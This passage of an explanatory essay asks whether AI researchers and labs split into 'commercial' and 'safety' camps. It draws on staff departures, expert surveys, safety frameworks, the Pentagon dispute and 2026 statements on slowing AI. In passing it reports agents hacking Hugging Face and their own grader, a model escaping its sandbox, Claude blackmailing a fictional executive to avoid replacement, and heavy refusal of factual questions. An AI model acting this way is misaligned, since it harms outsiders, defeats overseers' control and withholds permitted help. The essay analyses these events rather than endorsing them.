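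Silence also distorts the picture, but in the other direction. According to *OpenAI exodus*, William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, posted that he had resigned from OpenAI and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. Sutskever's farewell in May 2024 expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI safely under Altman, whom he had accused half a year earlier of a consistent pattern of lying. Because polite farewells can hide such serious complaints, it would be a mistake to count them as votes of confidence. Some of the departures listed in *OpenAI exodus* were also involuntary, since OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks.

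Reporters often join such cases into one story. In February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four senior people "loud quitting" from OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI within a week. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, and said so in The New York Times. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter about a world in peril and the difficulty of acting on one's values, and planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that Sharma hadn't said why he was leaving. It also mentioned two co-founders who had quit xAI, and presented all these exits as a sign of growing tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue. Only Hitzig's exit clearly fit that description, and she was worried about manipulation of users, not loss of control. Sharma had left Anthropic,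 which the two-camp story puts on the safety side.

When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2026, Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* compared the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band whose drummers keep dying. Its timeline of departures ran from Leike through Brundage to Andrea Vallone, who had worked on mental health. That much turnover is notable, whatever each person's reasons. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics had also left, after less than a year, but that OpenAI was losing business executives as well.

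Joshua Achiam's quiet departure from OpenAI does little to settle whether AI companies form two camps. He had led a team of seven that promoted OpenAI's mission inside the company. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team was gone and that he would become "chief futurist" (its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic). Achiam left in July 2026 after nearly nine years. According to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), he told staff that no single incident was behind his decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs. Someone who believes in the two camps can count this as another defection from the commercial side, but Achiam also chose not to join Anthropic, the supposed safety company.

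## Views and disagreements that the two labels leave out

Someone who, like Achiam, leaves OpenAI to work on safe AI but doesn't go to Anthropic has answered at least two questions: what to think of OpenAI, and whether to work at a frontier lab at all. People in AI disagree about several more. The labels "commercial" and "safety" are useful only if a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to the rest well. Surveys suggest that answers to questions about how dangerous AI is predict each other fairly well, but predict answers to other questions poorly.

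### Seven separate questions

Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will improve. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems in September 2026. People who expect fast progress also disagree about whether to welcome it, and doomers and accelerationists often expect it at about the same time.

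The two labels also leave out disagreement about how hard alignment will be. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares what two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, said about this on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yampolskiy likened permanent control of a superhuman AI to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second try after an extinction. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

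Yudkowsky has held both positions on whether to slow down. Justen quotes him writing in about 1998 that "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" was the meaning of life for the time being. (The singularity is a hypothetical point after which superhuman machines drive technological progress.) In a 2023 Time magazine article, he called for AI development to shut down altogether. He believed in superhuman machines both times. In between, he tried to work out how to design a benevolent one but never found an answer that satisfied him.

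People who are equally worried about AI disagree about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Keeping the best models on a company's own computers seems safer if the main danger is that terrorists will misuse AI, but publishing them seems safer if the main danger is that a few companies will have too much power. LeCun, who favours open models, argued on the podcast that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage.

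The question of who should make the rules for AI has united some people on the left and right. In 2025 David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, and others tried to penalize states that regulated AI. Justen recounts that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, opposed them alongside the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Bannon's part of the American right distrusts large technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values.

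People also differ over which harms to deal with first. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI at Google until her disputed dismissal in 2020, is a leading figure among researchers who put present harms first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to transform society the way electricity and the internet did, and reject both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts. Neither label suits these researchers, because they aren't selling AI products and don't fear superintelligence.

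People who fear AI disagree about whether they should build frontier models themselves. Many in Yudkowsky's circle think doing so is hypocritical. Karnofsky, who also takes the danger seriously, went to work at Anthropic. The argument for joining, as Justen summarizes it, is that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research on the most advanced systems, set standards that rivals feel pressure to match, and warn governments when something goes wrong. The argument against is that another strong competitor makes all the others hurry.

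### How well two labels could fit six questions

The question about building frontier models arises only for people who are already worried, but anyone can answer the other six. If each answer is yes or no, there are 64 possible combinations, and the two labels describe only two of them.

The labels could still work if most people were at or near one of those two combinations. If each person gave their camp's answer to each of the six questions with a probability of 0.75, independently of their other answers, about 18% of people (0.75 to the sixth power) would give their camp's answer to all six. The label would be wrong on at least one question for the other four in five. With a probability of 0.95, about 74% of people would fit their label on all six.

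Researchers can't directly observe which camp a person belongs to, but they can use a survey to measure how closely people's answers to different questions are related. The usual measure is the correlation, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they always match. In this invented case, the correlation is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability that a person gives their camp's answer.

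| Probability of giving the camp's answer | Correlation between any two answers | People who fit their label on all six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 0.85 | 0.49 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 74% |

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that people agree or disagree with their camp on each issue independently. Perhaps people who reject their camp's view on open models also tend to reject its view on government. More people would then agree with their camp on every issue, even with the same average level of agreement, but those who didn't would resemble one another and might need a third label.

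### What surveys of AI experts found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers the best evidence for two camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and to want AGI sooner. Other respondents expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

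The two outlooks concern the danger of AI and how fast to build it, which are both central to the story of two camps. They don't quite match those camps, though, because neither outlook is about making money. Field's respondents who took the risk less seriously also wanted AGI earlier.

Field built the diagram from the five statements with the strongest correlations, and linked two beliefs wherever the correlation between them was at least 0.25. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.25 meant that only 18% of people fitted their label on all six questions. Some of Field's links were stronger, and answers on a five-point scale aren't strictly comparable with yes-or-no answers, but the minimum is low. The diagram also groups statements, not people. The same statements would be correlated even if there were no camps and opinion ranged smoothly from relaxed to terrified, with most people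 somewhere in the middle.

Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Field's analysis puts these statements on opposite sides, but the percentages add up to 120%, so about a fifth or more of respondents must have agreed with both. A person can think that the danger is exaggerated and still want experts to look into it.

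People's jobs also didn't predict their answers in the way the two-camp story would suggest. Only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. People in industry disagreed slightly more strongly than safety researchers did, with average agreement scores of 1.86 and 2.14 out of 5. Safety researchers were also the group most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. However, they were only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

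Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). But the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their views barely changed, even if the passage was alarming. Five minutes' reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, so the result rules out neither explanation.

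A larger survey by Luye Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists into five groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the sizes of the groups in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. The largest group, at 41%, was "ambivalent". Its members saw both high risks and high benefits, so they don't fit a division into enthusiasts and worriers. Another 29% had ambiguous views, 21% were positive, almost 10% were sceptical, and hardly anyone was indifferent.

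An older survey by AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, found the same mixture. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers questioned in autumn 2023. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

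Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most hopeful for humanity. Of those who answered, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% wanted it much slower, and 16% much faster. On a separate question, 70% wanted society to give more priority to safety research. If the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample, at least a third of researchers wanted more safety work without wanting slower progress, a combination of views that the two labels leave out.

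These figures are now out of date. The respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem of the Millennium Prize type within 27 years, and AI did so in three years. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, though the two events sound almost the same.

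O'Donovan and colleagues object to the approach as well as the results. They think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Press coverage gave them some grounds for complaint. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all versions of the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That was the median answer, but a tenth of the respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 25% or more, so 5% was hardly a shared belief. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics that the survey used four wordings of the question. Three produced a median of 5% and the fourth produced 10%. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from a single odd question, but it can't show how many researchers would have mentioned extinction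 unprompted.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, which made theirs the largest survey of AI researchers. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", an open question, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, and about 3% named the pursuit of profit. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%.

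The 3% excludes related fears, which the researchers counted separately: "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified "safety" (nearly 2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Including them could raise the total to as much as 12%, or less if some answers fell under more than one heading. The question also asked for only one worry, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name fraud or propaganda, which are certain to happen. The two surveys are therefore compatible, since many researchers accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but few think of it first.

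The results on AGI fit the two labels least well. Some 51% of the researchers thought AGI inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed). So a belief that AGI is inevitable goes with views from both camps, though not necessarily in the same people. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10%, against 2%), a complaint that applies to both camps.

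Academics and people in industry differed less than one might expect. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of people in industry thought companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their work. Most respondents thought advanced models should be open-source, and two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. American experts surveyed by Pew Research Center in 2025 were similarly optimistic but cautious. 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, but O'Donovan and colleagues note that the experts as a group shared the public's wish for more regulation.

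Still, the labels reflect some real differences. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the fuller report on the 2024 survey, found that optimists and pessimists report different views on AI. Koçak and colleagues found that the debate about existential risk does have two sides. They used language models to extract people's conclusions from the podcast interviews, then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, meaning one person couldn't consistently hold both. On jobs it was 37%, and on human relationships 26%. The guests of one podcast aren't a sample of the field, and people invited to talk for hours may have unusually firm opinions. But the pattern fits the other surveys, in which a division into two sides describes the argument about extinction fairly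 well and arguments about other subjects less well.

None of these surveys reports separate results for OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than three-quarters of the researchers in the 2024 survey worked in universities or research organizations. The surveys can show that AI researchers in general don't form two camps, but the staff of these two companies, which hire people partly for their beliefs, could be more sharply divided.

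### Other ways to divide people

Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, sorted people into four groups by whether they wanted to speed AI up or slow it down, and whether they expected its effects to be moderate or world-shattering. An accelerationist like Verdon and a doomer like Yudkowsky both expect AI to transform the world, but disagree about whether to hurry. A business owner who thinks of AI as useful software may also want to hurry, but for an unrelated reason. Shear said he saw no significant difference between Altman and the board over timelines or danger, which would put them in the same group during the week when newspapers were describing them as opposites.

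In a New York Times essay of September 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders described three factions: doomsayers, who fear a distant catastrophe; reformers, who want to fix the harm AI does now; and warriors, who care about competition between companies and with China. The scheme separates reformers from doomsayers, whom Andreessen's manifesto grouped together. It is less useful for understanding the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the leaders of both companies have warned of catastrophe while competing, which puts them among both the doomsayers and the warriors.

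Justen's guide, written for journalists at a centre that Coefficient Giving funds, describes "tribes" whose members share beliefs, friendships, events and sources of money. He covers AI safety, AI ethics, the accelerationists and two rival groups around Trump, Bannon's and the "Tech Right", which absorbed much of the accelerationist movement. His funding gives him a reason to favour the safety tribe, but he describes its feuds in some detail and warns journalists against joining any tribe.

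By his definition, neither academic researchers nor people who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor are a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or pays lobbyists on their behalf. That definition makes sense for explaining who has influence, but it leaves out the majority of people in the large surveys. A reporter who interviewed one person from each tribe would therefore miss the most common opinions.

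Any scheme with more groups will fit people better, and one with 64 groups would fit everybody, so a better test of a label is whether it helps you predict answers to questions you haven't yet asked. If you know someone is a "doomer", you can predict roughly what they think about an off switch. The label is much less useful for predicting their views on copyright or open models, or whether they would take a job at Anthropic.

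### AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Some of the angriest critics also study the damage AI can do. They argued that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, use this dispute as an example of a false binary between AI ethics and AI safety.

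Some people want to put present harms first, partly because researchers have measured racial bias in facial recognition and in software that courts use for sentencing, while nobody has measured the chance of an AI takeover. They also distrust the motives of companies that warn of godlike machines, because such warnings advertise how powerful the companies' products are. Bristow and colleagues accept that businesses can profit from these warnings whether or not they are true. People on the safety side reply that nobody could learn from an extinction afterward, so somebody has to act before there is evidence. Both arguments could be right, and neither shows that the other group's work is useless.

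Their real disagreement is over whether attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other. It can, because newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures pass few laws on AI. But individuals don't seem to trade one worry for the other. In the 2024 survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable worried more than those who doubted it about both existential risk and privacy (5% against 2% for privacy). Some remedies would also serve both groups. For example, an outside inspector with access to a company's models could test them for bias and for dangerous capabilities.

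Bristow and colleagues worry that a false binary can become a true one as people sort themselves into two camps. Sorting leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side about something and so make that side harder to caricature. Bristow and colleagues recommend becoming a surprising validator, and testing disputed claims by experiment where possible. They also recommend that institutions set up different teams for different harms. The two groups could then work in the same institution, though someone would still have to decide how much money each team gets.

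Since then the two communities have moved away from their stereotypes. Justen writes that many people in AI safety now worry about job losses and the concentration of power as well as extinction. By his account, the ethics camp has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI, which he calls "Bluesky AI" after the social network. This group objects to the technology's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Its members tend to detest AI products more than safety advocates do, and he writes that a typical safety advocate loves riding in a driverless taxi.

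### Anthropic's break with parts of the safety movement

The safety side was divided before any of its members protested against Anthropic. In February 2026 the organizers of a private summit on existential risk polled attendees, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Their estimates of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25.

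Their priorities were also unexpected. About 73% wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example in a permanent dictatorship. But on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger the safety movement is famous for, an AI taking over by itself. One commenter suggested that the question may have confused some of them, because it was unclear whether spending more on one cause had to mean spending less on another.

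People even meant different things by "doom". One researcher in the comments put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly accepted a colleague's estimate that a takeover would end in human extinction about a quarter of the time. That implies about a 9% chance of extinction, so a reporter could accurately give this researcher's estimate of "doom" as 35% or 9%, depending on whether the word meant takeover or extinction.

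Other commenters thought the summit had missed much of the movement. One guessed that the circle it drew on accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk. Another listed five more groups: Yudkowsky's institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social side of the problem, and Anthropic. This commenter thought people around Anthropic were more favourable to racing than the summit's usual guests. If so, Anthropic represented only one faction of the safety side.

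The disagreement became public on 7 September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, quotes him as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing towards an AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had much the same fear but disagreed with Coxon about whether it was a reason to leave. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

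Some people thought there was no real disagreement. The researcher Parker Thayer suggested that Coxon's resignation was the start of a sophisticated publicity campaign for regulation. He pointed out that well-known doomers had spread the post within minutes, and that Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn both fund groups in that network and have invested in Anthropic. Musk, who owns a competitor, called the affair a "psy op". The financial ties are real, but the rapid sharing is weak evidence of a campaign, because people who share a fear follow one another online and repeat one another's posts without being told to. A campaign to benefit Anthropic would also probably not have started by accusing the company of gambling with people's lives weeks before it sold shares to the public.

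In October, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. The same month, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine criticisms of Anthropic. He objected to its deals for $500 billion worth of computing, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of its safety framework that dropped promises to slow down or stop unilaterally. He also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a faulty set-up best explained incidents of Claude hacking outsiders, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

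In a long reply, Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better, but defended the new framework's flexibility as necessary. He called the purchases of computing power ordinary business. He wrote that many of the things Calvin disliked were "consequences of Anthropic's basic theory of change", the race to the top. He also gave his own list of sacrifices made for safety, including support for a Californian AI law, strict safeguards against biological weapons and the delay of Mythos.

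Neither list refutes the other, because they concern different questions. Amodei's shows that Anthropic will give up money for safety, which counts against the charge that its concern is only marketing. Calvin's shows that it is also building more powerful AI as fast as it can, which Amodei hardly disputes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reached a mixed verdict for this reason. He accepted that Anthropic had made real sacrifices, though he thought circumstances had forced it to in several cases, and he judged its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. A company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks that which of these matters more depends on how hard alignment is. If careful people with good methods can solve it, Anthropic might succeed, but if they can't, the outlook is grim whichever company is ahead.

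On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Coxon spoke to them. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reported the protest and also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Adler said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

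Adler didn't say how many researchers he meant, and no survey has measured the number. Someone could agree with his remark and still think Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, since the company in the lead is the most likely to build something uncontrollable first.

A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company had tried to create a race to the top and remained true to its vision. This reply restates the strategy that the company's critics reject, and it doesn't address the protesters' demand. That demand is harder to dismiss than Adler's remark, because a ban that applied to every lab would not by itself make Anthropic fall behind other labs.

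## What the companies on each side have done

The two-camp story only partly describes how the companies behave. If it were fully accurate, Anthropic would keep stricter rules than OpenAI, have fewer accidents, turn down more money and be the first to slow down. Outsiders can partly check each of these, and Anthropic does better on several, most clearly in refusing terms that the Pentagon wanted. But both companies have weakened their safety rules, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public while OpenAI put off doing so, saying it had safety work to finish.

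### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. In both, the company promised that if a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would not release the model, or in some cases develop it further, until particular safeguards were in place.

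Both companies have since loosened these promises because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic went further in early 2026. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make it safe.

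The two-camp story predicts OpenAI's change but not Anthropic's, which is arguably the larger retreat because it covers development as well as release. Anthropic also had more to give up. The best defence of both changes is that one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on, and that a company shouldn't promise what it doesn't expect to do. The objection is that the promises were meant for exactly this situation, since a company hardly needs a written rule to be careful when caution doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

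Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious thing for a chief executive to put in writing, but it leaves the judgment to Anthropic's leaders, whereas the company's older policy tied a halt to test results.

### Grades, tests and research

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, with Anthropic's score slightly higher, and Google DeepMind received a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all scored in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people.

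Anthropic's first place fits the two-camp description, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was much smaller than the gap between those two and Meta or xAI. The index also relies heavily on what companies publish, so it partly measures openness, and a company with good practices that disclosed little would score badly.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure, refusing up to 70% of them in one set of tests. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong. They were also better than Claude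 at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules.

On misuse, the difference between two of OpenAI's models was at least as striking as any difference between the companies, whereas the story of two camps would lead you to expect one company's models to be safer throughout. All these models are long out of date, but the tests remain unusual because each company let its main competitor look for faults in its models and publish what it found.

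Published research doesn't separate the two sides neatly either. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a joint paper urging developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Anthropic has published unflattering experiments on its own models, including one in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. OpenAI has published work on models that scheme against their developers. The number of papers is a poor measure of effort. The share of computing power that goes to safety would be a better one, as Leike's complaint about his team suggests, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes it in a form that allows comparison.

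### Security incidents

OpenAI has had the most serious known accident. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where a company runs a system it doesn't yet trust.

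This record roughly fits the two-camp story. But Amodei warned against treating the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. Anthropic is OpenAI's main competitor, so he could have gained from blaming OpenAI alone, which makes the admission more credible. But he was also arguing for rules that would cover everyone, and an industry-wide problem strengthened his case.

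One very bad incident can't show how often each company has accidents. Working that out would require knowing how many agents each one runs, what it allows them to do, and how hard it looks for misbehaviour afterwards. A company that looks harder will find more, so it may seem less safe.

### The Pentagon dispute, February and March 2026

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI. By early 2026 the department, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

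Amodei explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, but that a private company should not dictate how the military uses what it buys.

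The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI for the department's classified networks.

OpenAI's contract allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. Altman said it still included much the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had wanted. To enforce these limits, OpenAI relied on laws and military policies cited in the contract, and on keeping its models on cloud servers, where it could run its own safeguards and its staff could stay involved. Critics made the same point as Amodei, that a contract that defers to the law can't prevent legal surveillance. A few days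 later Altman announced additional wording on the surveillance of Americans and admitted that the hurried deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

In a leaked message to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's account of the deal "mendacious" and "safety theater", Goldman reported. Amodei later apologized for the message's tone.

Anthropic sued in March. On the 26th, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered that case. These early rulings concerned the government's powers and Anthropic's right to speak, and did not settle which company's terms offered better protection.

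This episode fits the two-camp story better than any other in which the two companies faced the same choice. Anthropic gave up government business and accepted a serious legal risk to keep two restrictions, and OpenAI took the work. But both companies accepted military work by 2026, which the two-camp story can obscure. Goldman noted a Washington Post report that the US military was using Claude, inside a targeting system called Maven, to help choose targets in Iran. OpenAI had removed explicit bans on military and warfare uses from its policies in 2024.

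Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should enforce limits that both said they wanted. Anthropic wanted its own contract to forbid certain uses, while OpenAI was more willing to rely on the law and technical controls. OpenAI's objection to letting a company overrule an elected government was not obviously commercial, although it won a contract as a result.

### The September 2026 statements on pacing

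On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on safety could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

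His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. The precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
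3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei did not propose to stop training, and he thought the democracies should slow down by no more than the lead that American companies hold over Chinese ones. If that lead were eight months, a ten-month delay would put developers who had not slowed down ahead. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he argued, researchers would have a great deal to study in an extra year or two.

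*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the responses, which came within hours. Musk posted, "Dario is right." Altman then wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct".

*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had appeared in Axios three days earlier, so Anthropic was not leading a reluctant OpenAI here. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman followed his post with a longer statement saying that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down. He warned of losing control of powerful systems and of concentrating AI in a few hands. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that he also supported independent auditors and shared standards.

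The companies gave up little by agreeing that day, and they had reasons to do so. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggested that restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

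By the end of November each company had taken steps that would count under Sacks's test. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. This may have been a separate pause from the one Heath reported in August. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. These steps were short, and each company chose its own.

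Agreeing on a common limit has proved harder. In October Altman explained to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that efforts to get every developer to agree would meet a "reality check". On 30 November Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with room to loosen them as safety methods improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

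They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each successive piece of a text before seeing it, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model scores 10 if it gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten, and 5 if it gives each a probability of one in five, so lower is better. Anyone with access to a model can calculate its score on a text the model hasn't seen. But the score measures how well a single model predicts text, and the agents at Hugging Face were dangerous partly because they worked together and had tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out more basic gaps. OpenAI did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that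 broke the rules.

### Going public, and who controls the companies

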